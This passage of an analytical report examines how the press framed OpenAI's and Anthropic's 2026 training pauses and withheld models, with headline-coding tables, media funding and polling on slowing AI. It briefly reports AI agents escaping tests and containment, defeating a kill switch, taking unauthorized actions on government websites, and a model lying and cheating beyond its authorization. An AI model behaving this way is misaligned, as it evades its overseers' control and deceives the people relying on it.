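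"Delay" was accurate in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) used the word three days after the first announcement and explained that OpenAI would eventually release Astra, which it did 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Reporters who used the word again in September may have assumed that events would follow the same course. "Delays" will look more accurate in hindsight if GPT-6.2 is largely a corrected GPT-6.1, but the version numbers alone don't show whether it is, and nobody writing on 29 September could have known.

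The verb also affects how much OpenAI seems to have given up. "Delays" suggests it lost some weeks of sales, while "scraps" suggests it lost a whole product. Commercial cost is one of the few outward signs of sincerity, so a reader who saw only "delays" had less reason to believe OpenAI than one who saw "scraps".

### Coding twenty stories

The table below applies the five tests to 20 stories about the companies' own decisions. The coding covers only the headline and the opening sentence or summary line. A story counts as using the prudence frame if it gives the risk as the reason for the decision, offers no other motive and does not mock the company's explanation.

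The first reports were easy to classify. OpenAI gave the August news to Axios first, and *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) attributed the decision entirely to the risk. The headline of *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) and the first sentence of *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) did the same. The clearest exception was *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), written when OpenAI was considering a joint slowdown with its competitors. "Seizes on" fits the marketing frame because it suggests that the company was exploiting public fear to look good.

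| Event | Source | Words that decided the coding | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra slowed, 7–8 August | Axios | "citing cyber capabilities" | Prudence |
| Astra slowed, 7–8 August | Constantin | "over 'critical' cyber risk" | Prudence |
| Astra slowed, 7–8 August | The Straits Times | "to implement stricter safeguards" | Prudence |
| First pause, 18–20 August | ABC News | "to ensure the technology's safety" | Prudence |
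| First pause, 18–20 August | Axios | "blinks first" | Race |
| First pause, 18–20 August | Fortune | "announces new security protocols" | Prudence |
| First pause, 18–20 August | Harrison Dupré | "due to security and alignment concerns" | Prudence |
| First pause, 18–20 August | Heath | "shifted resources towards safety" | Prudence |
| Anthropic's pause, 1–2 September | Axios | "after Claude took unauthorized actions" | Prudence |
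| Anthropic's pause, 1–2 September | Nolan | "amid concerns over rogue agent attacks" | Prudence |
| Possible joint slowdown, 11 September | Siddiqui | "seizes on rogue AI fears" | Marketing |
| Second pause, late September | Condon | "as reports of AI agents going rogue mount" | Prudence |
| Second pause, late September | TechSpot | "after a model escaped containment" | Prudence |
| GPT-6.1 withheld, 28–29 September | CBS News | "over safety concerns" | Prudence |
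| GPT-6.1 withheld, 28–29 September | Gangwar | "because it lied, cheated" | Prudence |
| GPT-6.1 withheld, 28–29 September | Gizchina | "Over Safety Concerns" | Prudence |
| GPT-6.1 withheld, 28–29 September | Hale | "following widespread security worries" | Prudence |
| GPT-6.1 withheld, 28–29 September | Moon | "over deceptive behavior" | Prudence |
| GPT-6.1 withheld, 28–29 September | NPR | "over security concerns" | Prudence |
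| GPT-6.1 withheld, 28–29 September | Ray | "Didn't Quite Meet the Bar" | Prudence |

Eighteen of the 20 stories use the prudence frame, one uses the race frame, and one uses the marketing frame. None uses the factional or ideology frame. The sample is illustrative because the stories were not chosen at random, all are in English, and only one reader coded them.

The total also depends on a generous coding rule. None of the 20 openings calls the decision reasonable, so a coder who required explicit approval would find no prudence frames. Most of these stories repeat the company's reason. This is normal for breaking news, but it means readers see the company's explanation before any other.

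The 20 stories are also not independent of one another. Gangwar relied on a report in The Wall Street Journal, Moon relied on one in The New York Times, and Gizchina linked to an online discussion of the Journal's report. Counting all three therefore counts some of the same reporting more than once. Syndicated copies would make this worse, so the table leaves them out. One of them, The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026), ran Condon's report under a headline that dropped the cause. A coder who read only that headline would answer no to all five questions.

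Even two careful coders could get a poor reliability score on such a lopsided sample. If a second coder also found the prudence frame in 18 stories but disagreed with the first about two, one in each direction, they would agree on 90% of the stories, but Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.44.

Three stories were hard to code.

The line under the headline of Constantin's story reads, "For once, it is slowing down." This presents the risk as OpenAI's reason for slowing down but implies that the company is usually reckless. Constantin quoted an OpenAI safety researcher who was proud of "erring on the side of caution", then asked whether the company had acted too late, since its agents had already escaped from tests at least three times in three weeks. The story counts as prudence with an unfavourable tone because Constantin doubted OpenAI's record but not its motive.

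**Harrison Dupré.** In the headline, OpenAI detects "Dark Signs", and the article calls the pause an "indefinite training halt". OpenAI's announcement supports "indefinite" only for the largest planned run, which had no restart date. The article explains the two-week limit later. Above the headline is the label "Safety Dance", the title of a 1980s pop song. Some coders would take that as a hint that the pause was a performance and also mark the marketing frame. A pun seems like too little evidence for that, but coders would need a written rule to that effect in advance.

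The headline and opening of Nolan's story give safety as the reason for Anthropic's pause. In the third paragraph, Nolan wrote that each company now seemed to be trying to look more concerned about safety than the other. A coder who read that far would add the race frame, and perhaps the marketing frame. The short extract makes the story look less suspicious of the companies' motives than it is, and the same could be true of other stories in the table.

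Siddiqui's story has the opposite problem. The headline is mocking, but the article soberly describes resignations, security incidents and Altman's doubt that competitors would agree to slow down.

### How coverage changed between August and September

In the table, the share of stories using the prudence frame barely changed, from seven of eight in August to 11 of 12 in September. The rest of the reporting changed more as OpenAI repeated its pause, more incidents came to light and its rivals joined in.

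News coverage treated OpenAI's pauses as less remarkable once they recurred. In August, Axios suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to slow its own model over hacking risks, and Fortune called the training pause the company's first in response to safety concerns. By late September, Condon was reporting a pause for "the second time in three months". A second pause could mean that OpenAI keeps its promises or that its earlier repairs had failed, and Condon did not say which. Even so, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, its fourth such announcement in under eight weeks, Gizchina's summary still remarked that this "seems strange" coming from OpenAI.

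The new incidents gave reporters sources outside the company, which they had lacked in August. OpenAI's first announcement rested on its own tests of an unreleased model. In September, Condon could also quote the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education, whose websites OpenAI's agents had searched, and Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agencies said they had found no access to private information and no damage. Their statements confirmed that OpenAI was responding to real events, which supports the prudence frame. But the same events raised the question of whether OpenAI could control its models. TechSpot's headline ended "and its kill switch failed". A reader might accept that the pause was sincere and still conclude that the company was careless, a combination that none of the five frames covers.

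On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July incidents. Axios had presented OpenAI's pause as a standoff between the two companies, reporting that OpenAI had "blinked first" and contrasting the pause with Anthropic's claim that it did not need one. Anthropic's own stoppage was probably under way, or only just over, when that headline appeared. The companies seemed to be at odds partly because OpenAI announced its pause earlier. Axios corrected the picture two weeks later, writing that "now, we know Anthropic did the same".

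In an essay of 12 September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whether or not competitors did so, and Altman made the same promise. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz pointed out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

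Most headlines reported Amodei's call for a slowdown without suspicion. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) included his reason in the headline, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quoted him calling that growth a "warning sign". Four days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) added that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

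Agreement among rivals made it difficult to describe caution as one company's defeat, but critics still questioned whether the companies meant what they said. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* had already accused both companies of "paying lip service" to global rules while continuing their own development. The New York politician Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's opposition to compulsory outside audits. The launch of GPT-6 Astra gave critics more material, since OpenAI had welcomed the world to "the AGI era" nine days before Altman agreed that everyone should slow down.

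Coverage also kept the race frame but shifted it from companies to countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* put the president's complaint about "very negative forces" above its headline, so readers saw his objection before Amodei's argument.

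Headlines in this sample kept giving safety as the reason for the companies' decisions, while the articles focused more on whether the companies were competent and whether their actions matched their words. The coverage therefore did not simply move from trust to suspicion. The repeated pauses, the incidents and the rivals' agreement all came within about five weeks, so this sample cannot show which of them affected the coverage most.

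### Was it really about safety?

Reporters and critics mentioned three other possible reasons for the pauses: a shortage of computing power, the companies' plans to sell shares, and fear of losing staff.

OpenAI was short of computing power in September. Siddiqui reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing customers, who were using the new Astra models heavily. The line under the headline called this and the safety news a "double-pause", although the article treated them as separate announcements.

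The shortage that Siddiqui described came from customers using a model that OpenAI released on 3 September, so it cannot explain the decisions of 7 and 18 August. OpenAI's new safeguards also used computing power. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. A shortage is a more plausible explanation for the second training pause, because stopping a training run could free chips to serve customers. But none of these reports contains evidence that OpenAI moved chips for that purpose, and the company could have reduced its training without disclosing that its models had misbehaved.

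Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, at valuations that Nolan put in the trillions of dollars. Axios mentioned this in the second sentence of its 18 August article. Both articles noted that the pauses coincided with the planned share sales, but neither claimed that the sales caused the pauses, which leaves readers to infer a connection.

A coming share sale could encourage a company to pause training or discourage it from doing so. Caution might reassure investors, but falling behind or admitting that it cannot control its product might alarm them. Nolan described the companies as trying to show concern for safety without slowing so much that customers left. Because a share sale could explain a pause or the absence of one equally well, the explanation is hard to test.

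OpenAI managed the publicity carefully. It gave Axios the first story on Astra and briefed reporters before its August announcement. This is consistent with preparing for a share sale, but large companies handle most important news this way. It also did not guarantee favorable coverage, since Axios ran the "blinks first" headline.

In a post that Berkowitz quoted, venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made a more specific accusation, that Amodei's September essay was a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. That accusation concerns the rules Amodei wanted for the industry, and would not explain why Anthropic had stopped some of its own training a month earlier.

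**Staff.** This explanation has better evidence. Freedman, of the nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. Axios listed four recent departures: the head of ethics, the head of safety systems, the chief futurist and a former leader of safety teams. Axios did not report why any of them left, and Freedman does not work at OpenAI. But hundreds of employees at both companies had signed the July petition, so managers had good reason to think many staff were worried. Nolan found that some people in the industry considered the pauses a direct result of the petition.

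Anthropic faced the same pressure in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned on 8 September and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. The New York Times opened its report on Amodei's essay by noting that it came days after the resignation, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Berkowitz wrote more cautiously that the essay was not "necessarily a direct response". Coxon left after Anthropic had disclosed its pause, so slowing down did not keep all of the company's staff, if that was one of its aims.

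Fear of losing staff also differs from the other two explanations because it depends on the danger. Researchers who threaten to resign over safety believe the risk is real. A manager who pauses training to keep them may care mostly about recruitment, but is still acting on the judgement of the people who know the models best. Treating "safety" and "staff" as rival motives would hide this connection.

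Some evidence also supports OpenAI's own account of its August decisions. The Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and committed OpenAI to pausing development at the critical threshold, Fortune reported. OpenAI made that promise long before the summer's petition or the rush to use GPT-6 Astra, so the pause can be explained without a hidden motive. Keeping the promise does not prove that executives were sincere, since breaking it publicly would have been embarrassing. The evidence is also weaker because OpenAI judged its own model and began rewriting the framework in August.

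Anthropic no longer had such a commitment. In February it had withdrawn its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its controls, arguing that a developer who stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. It still stopped some training that summer, and told Axios that it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

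## How the five cases compare, and why coverage differs

In 2023, reporters explained a decision at OpenAI as a conflict between groups with different beliefs, while in 2026 most opened their stories with a company's own safety reason. The table compares the five cases. GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview have separate rows because outsiders had far more evidence about Claude Mythos Preview. The last two columns are based on the comparisons in earlier sections, not on counts of all the coverage.

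| Case | Who decided | Specific reason published? | Who spoke first | Could outsiders check it? | Leading frames | Did they change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Yes, tentatively | OpenAI, to selected journalists | Not until later that year | Prudence, overstated in headlines; marketing among researchers | Little |
| Altman's removal, 2023 | OpenAI's board | No | The board, then Altman's allies | Not until the testimony of 2024 to 2026 | Factional, ideology | Yes, to Altman's honesty |
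| Military use of Claude, 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, in detail | Both sides, within days | The contract terms, but not Claude's reliability | Prudence; a company overriding elected officials | Yes, to winning and losing in court |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, in detail | Anthropic | Partly at once, more by June | Prudence, marketing | Unclear |
| Requests for a way to slow AI, 2026 | Anthropic, then employees of several companies | Yes | The people making the request | The wording, but not the forecast behind it | Prudence, often overstated | Little, though "pace" replaced "pause" |
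| Training pauses and GPT-6.1, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | OpenAI, through Axios in August | Little in August, more in September | Prudence | Not in the openings; the articles turned to competence |

When a company published a specific reason for its decision, reporters usually led with it. The Pentagon dispute fits this pattern least well. Anthropic explained its decision at length, but officials gave a competing account, and their insults appeared in headlines too.

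Speaking first also seems to help. OpenAI's board was the exception, since it spoke first in 2023 but lost control of the story within a day. It was also the only decision-maker that gave no specific reason, so the table can't separate the advantage of speaking first from the advantage of giving one.

The framing tended to change when new witnesses gave their accounts, as happened at the Musk trial and when federal agencies described what OpenAI's agents had done on their websites. GPT-2 was the exception. Writers in 2026 were still repeating the version from the headlines, long after outsiders could test the model.

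This comparison depends heavily on the 2023 case, the only one without a published reason. Dismissing a famous chief executive differs from delaying a model in many other ways, so the missing reason may not explain the difference in coverage.

### Who supplied the story

Companies supply a great deal of AI news. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen cites a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles about AI followed industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry also provided 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as universities. Reporters probably depend on companies even more when they cover an unreleased model that nobody outside the company can test.

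OpenAI gave the news about Astra to Axios before anyone else. The Axios exclusive drew on OpenAI's announcement, remarks by its staff at a security conference, a White House official and earlier statements by Anthropic, but quoted no independent security researcher. It reported that OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown, but it also repeated the mistaken claim that Anthropic had called for a global pause in June.

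The favorable framing of OpenAI's decision more likely came from the company's public statement, which every reporter could read, than from early access. Outlets without early access gave the same reason for the slowdown as the exclusive did, including *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) on the same day and *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) four days later. Axios ran its "blinks first" headline 11 days after the exclusive.

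A company can shape coverage more effectively by briefing several outlets at once. On 1 September, days before a broad release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the "critical" threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) both appeared at 4 p.m. Eastern time, one on Axios and one in Fortune. The matching times and nearly matching headlines suggest an embargo. Both headlines stressed the limits on access, though "OpenAI to release model it rates critical" would have been just as accurate and much less reassuring.

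Unnamed insiders mattered most in 2023, when one anonymous source gave Bloomberg the best available evidence for a safety motive. Sworn testimony later shifted coverage toward other explanations. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) described the former directors' complaints as concerns about honesty and integrity. Some coverage kept the older account. In December 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) still attributed the attempt to remove Altman to "the effective altruists who helped found the organization". Toner and McCauley, the directors with known links to that movement, were not founders.

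The Wall Street Journal, not OpenAI, broke the news that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026) compared how 15 outlets covered the decision and found no dispute about the facts. Some outlets treated it as proof that safety standards were holding, while others saw it as positioning before a possible share sale. Right-leaning outlets had not covered the cancellation.

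That comparison is useful only as a lead. Language models carried it out, and the judge was Claude, which is made by OpenAI's main rival. The comparison also appeared within hours of the first reports, so the right-leaning outlets may have been slower to cover the story.

Sourcing explains a lot about the coverage of these cases. It mattered whether reporters had a stated reason to repeat and whether anyone with direct knowledge contradicted it, but whether the story was an exclusive made little difference. Content analysis by Vicsek and colleagues is consistent with this, as they found the most favourable coverage where only people with a stake in a product spoke.

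### What different desks asked

Headlines about OpenAI's decisions in August and September show little evidence that business, political, security and technology reporters each favour a particular frame, even though they write for different readers. Fortune, a business magazine, led with hacking concerns, just as the security press did.

The security press reported the scope of the slowdown more clearly. Muncaster's headline kept the word "some", so readers could tell that work on Astra continued. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, specified exactly what had stopped within the first two paragraphs, then discussed what this meant for security teams. General outlets were more likely to blur the scope and timing, though two security articles are a small sample.

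Reporters' specialties made a larger difference in the Pentagon dispute, which contained several stories. Defence technology reporters wrote about moving software off Claude, and legal reporters wrote about statutes. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) described the dispute as business competition, in which "rivals swooped in" and accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused. Futrelle's *The AI Sector’s Crass Bid for Media Domination* (2026), in the left-wing magazine The Nation, presented it as a moral tale of Anthropic's "small stand" against killer drones and OpenAI's "cravenly speedy" deal.

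These two accounts describe the same sequence of events, and both would lead a reader to think OpenAI had agreed without conditions, because they leave out its claim to have kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third.

Within a single outlet, however, the desk covering a story is a poor predictor of its frame. In about three months, Axios published a prudence story about Astra, a race story about the first training pause, and a story about trust at the Musk trial. A reporter's specialism seems to determine which follow-up question they ask, but it has less influence on the reason given for the decision.

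### What is easy to report

Readers need little technical explanation to follow a quarrel between famous people. Before the Musk trial, Axios' *Musk vs. Altman is about what we don't already know* (2026) told readers that what mattered, almost regardless of the verdict, was whether either man could expose damaging information about the other. To judge Musk's actual claim, readers would need to know about charity law and OpenAI's history.

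Companies encourage this interest in rivalry. In February 2026 Anthropic spent millions of dollars on its first Super Bowl advertisements, which were satirical, and in Fortune, Goldman (2026) described the company's rivalry with OpenAI as a contest over "perception, positioning, and power". A company that advertises this way has little reason to complain when reporters cover it as a competitor.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who argues that shallow or sensational stories cost less to produce than careful ones and often attract more readers. Lee thinks the best technology journalism mostly appears in specialist publications, which would fit the accuracy of the security press in August.

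Conflict doesn't always shape the coverage, though. Of the 20 openings about OpenAI's pauses compared earlier, 18 used the prudence frame and only one used the race frame. The most likely reason is that copying a company's explanation is even easier than reporting a quarrel, since it takes only one on-the-record source and the story can be online in minutes. Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* compares AI coverage to the shockwave after a bomb, because the coverage follows an announcement.

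Newsrooms may routinely favour whichever story is easiest to produce that day. In August 2026 that was OpenAI's announcement. In November 2023 it was the account from Altman's supporters, because the board gave reporters almost nothing to repeat. This habit would explain the coverage in both cases, but the explanation is a guess made after looking at them. Researchers could test it by checking whether stories written within a few hours of an announcement stay closer to the company's wording than those written days later.

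### Who pays for AI journalism

Some people suspect that money is a simpler explanation. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. Tani reported in Semafor that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. The reporter held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places journalists in newsrooms and pays them. One of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks and appeared in the story. NBC then added a disclosure.

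Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the institute among the centre's backers, along with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and several other funders, some of them tied to effective altruism. Fellows have worked at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and The Guardian, among others. The 2026 fellowship offers most fellows $60,000 to $80,000 and a nine-month placement (*Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*), which gives a newsroom that has just laid people off a reporter at no cost.

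Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that OpenAI was attacking the reporters instead of answering their findings. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervised the fellows. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Tani credited the fellows with newsworthy scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but still advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor itself had briefly taken a fellow but ended the arrangement before publishing any of the fellow's work.

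The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* tried to show that the money has changed what readers see. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But people on an AI journalism fellowship will naturally write about AI safety, and the Examiner gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Many of the topics it listed, such as deepfakes, biased models and the energy used by data centres, are present-day harms, which critics of effective altruism often accuse the movement of neglecting.

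Funders can influence which subjects get covered without editing the articles. Talking Biz News' *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting* describes grants of up to $15,000 and a particular interest in investigations of leading AI companies and potential harms. The grants will presumably produce more of these stories, which would shift news coverage as a whole even if every article is fair.

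AI companies spend far more. Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to pay for new local newsletters at Axios, and that the deal has since grown to 13 newsletters over three years. Axios does not mention the deal in most of its coverage of OpenAI, including the Astra exclusive. It did mention the deal in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), a story about OpenAI's journalism grants.

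Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, told Columbia Journalism Review that both sides assumed "we're gonna write what we write" and that readers could judge for themselves. Readers can do that only if they have been told about the deal. On content, the evidence so far favors VandeHei. Axios has covered lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in teenagers' suicides, and it used the phrase "blinks first", which a company hoping to buy flattery would not have wanted. Nobody has shown that Axios takes a gentler tone elsewhere, though a few tough stories don't rule it out.

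Much of the press that covers these companies has similar ties to them. OpenAI and Microsoft put $10 million in money and software credits into another newsroom fellowship programme, ProPublica reported when it joined the programme. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, has a licensing deal with OpenAI worth up to $250 million over five years, according to The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm*. The Journal broke the GPT-6.1 story despite the deal. Other publishers have the opposite interest. The New York Times, for example, is suing OpenAI over copyright, and its publisher has accused AI companies of theft, as The Nation (2026) recounts.

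Ownership gives a company more direct control than a grant does. In spring 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology, and promised it editorial independence. Futrelle, citing the Financial Times, put the price in the "low hundreds of millions". Critics had found the show friendly to technology executives long before the sale, so glowing interviews after it would be weak evidence that the purchase had changed anything.

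By contrast, a site called The Wire by Acutus has a clear slant, but its funding is uncertain. Johnston, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, found in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the site published machine-written articles attacking critics of the AI industry and sent interview requests under invented names. Tom's Hardware counted 94 articles. Johnston also traced links through public relations firms to a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Futurism called this "not a smoking gun" and found only four posts on X that linked to the site.

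This funding doesn't explain the differences in the table very well. Axios framed OpenAI in opposite ways within two weeks under the same contract, and the 2023 coverage came before the Axios deal. A proper test would compare an outlet's stories from before and after it took the money, and compare both sets with stories from similar outlets that took none.

### Too much alarm, or too much contest

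Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, argues in the Freethink article that reporters amplify warnings of doom and leave out who is behind them. She cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. A Guardian writer said an article on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. When a story raises fears of AI out of control, Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. She is thinking mainly of effective altruism and the related rationalist movement.

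Nielsen grants that early headlines about generative AI came closer to her description, but points out that most research finds that AI coverage is led by industry and generally positive. The European Parliament report described earlier is consistent with that research.

Weiss-Blatt's complaint about alarm fits some of the first headlines in these cases, most clearly the "too dangerous" ones about GPT-2. In 2026, OpenAI's complaint about GPT-6.1, as The Stochastic Parrot quotes it, concerned "staying within scope and authorization" and how the model communicated with users. Gangwar wrote in the headline that the model "lied, cheated". Weiss-Blatt advises against language that gives AI human motives, so she would presumably object to that headline. OpenAI's phrasing is too mild, since few readers would guess from it that the model had deceived anyone.

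Her remedy is weaker. Several writers followed it in November 2023, but the directors' ties to effective altruism did little to explain why they dismissed Altman. Knowing who funds a person's ideas helps explain why they worry about AI, but not why they made a particular decision. In the summer of 2026 the warnings came largely from the companies themselves, so a reporter asking her third question would have to look at investors and customers as well as philanthropists.

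Roth (2026) makes the opposite complaint, from the left, in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, an opinion piece for the news site Truthout. Roth argues that reporters treat AI as a race between companies, countries or billionaires and neglect what it will do to everyone else. Roth borrows a rule from the journalism professor Jay Rosen, who wants coverage of "not the odds, but the stakes". That means explaining what will happen to readers if one side wins, rather than which side is likely to win.

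Roth drew examples from 104 articles about the Musk trial in major American newspapers. Reporters called Musk and Altman "titans", described their clothes and followed the market value of their companies. One source told The Washington Post to expect the Hindenburg landing on the Titanic. The examples are revealing, but Roth did not publish a count of how many articles took this approach. The judge had also announced on the first day that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, which partly explains the courtroom reporters' focus. Axios covered both the personalities and safety, presenting Altman's testimony as a test of whether either man would put safety ahead of money and control.

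The coverage of Altman's removal supports Roth almost completely, as do the reports that described the Pentagon rulings as victories and defeats. But Fortune's article on Mythos Preview clearly covered stakes, describing possible attacks on banks, power grids and hospitals, and most articles about OpenAI's pauses opened with a danger rather than a winner.

Roth might not be satisfied with those articles either. The stakes he has in mind are mainly social power, jobs, inequality and the environment, and a story about hacking can leave all of them out. Later Truthout pieces made this explicit. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) argued that two seemingly opposed letters from the AI industry pointed "toward the same future". Higdon's October article, *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms*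 (2026), objected to doomsday talk almost as strongly as Weiss-Blatt does, but Higdon thinks such talk protects the industry from regulation, while she thinks it encourages too much regulation.

Which of the two criticisms applies therefore depends more on the moment than on the outlet. Alarm was most common in headlines about what a model could do. Contest framing became dominant once a story had two named opponents, such as Musk and Altman or Amodei and Hegseth.

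## What framing does to public support for slowing down

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so a company that delays a model for safety reasons probably starts with a sympathetic public. The evidence on whether news framing can strengthen or weaken that sympathy seems to be indirect. Researchers have tested how messages about AI change people's fears and, less often, their support for regulation, but no published experiment appears to have tested how people react to different accounts of a company's own safety decision.

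### What Americans tell pollsters

The best recent figure comes from an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll, in which 64% of American adults said AI in the United States is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% chose "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", but 54% of Republicans said so too.

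This poll used a probability sample, which means the pollsters selected people at random to invite. Many polls on slowing AI rely on volunteers from online panels. Pollsters can weight volunteers' responses to match the population by age or party, but volunteers may still differ from other people in ways that weighting doesn't correct, such as how much they use AI.

The interviews took place between 24 and 28 September 2026, just as OpenAI announced its second training pause and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Some respondents had probably just read that AI companies were worried about their own models. A single poll cannot show whether that news affected their answers.

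CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days before the AP-NORC interviews ended, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But majorities also support a pause when pollsters propose one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, found that just under two thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and nearly three quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Many people must have supported both, although they are different policies.

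Other pollsters asked about more specific proposals. Verasight asked about a pause that would last until stronger regulations exist (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*). Just Capital, a nonprofit that promotes responsible business, asked about a pause or slowdown to allow more careful evaluation (*People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

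| Source | Interviews | Sample | Question or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, probability sample | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| Just Capital | 18 August 2026 | 1,000 adults, online non-probability sample | Pause or slow AI to evaluate each release more carefully | 72% support |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, online volunteers | Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
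| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | The same | Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks | 67% favour, 16% oppose |

### How the wording changes the answer

Support for a ban fell by 42 percentage points when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Depending on the question cited, a reporter could truthfully write that voters prefer a ban by more than three to one or that they reject it by more than three to one. The AI Policy Institute thinks voters who chose a ban over no regulation were opposing unregulated AI more than they were asking for a ban, which seems right.

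The descriptions of the policy options also contained arguments. The option without regulation made users responsible for anything illegal, while the standards option promised safeguards against AI that helps make bioweapons or evades human control. Few people would oppose such safeguards. The same survey's questions about local data centres allow a cleaner comparison because the wording of the ban stayed the same. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules and 38% when the alternative included safeguards.

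Poll questions about a pause can also contain a news frame. Just Capital described the purpose of a pause as more careful evaluation, which is the prudence frame. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and that it would end once stronger regulations were in place, but mentioned no drawbacks. Neither poll measured how many people would support an open-ended pause if they were also warned about jobs or China.

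The format of a survey question also affects how much support it finds. In the June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Respondents tend to agree with statements put to them, especially on unfamiliar subjects, so the figure would probably have been lower if they had been asked to choose between two policies.

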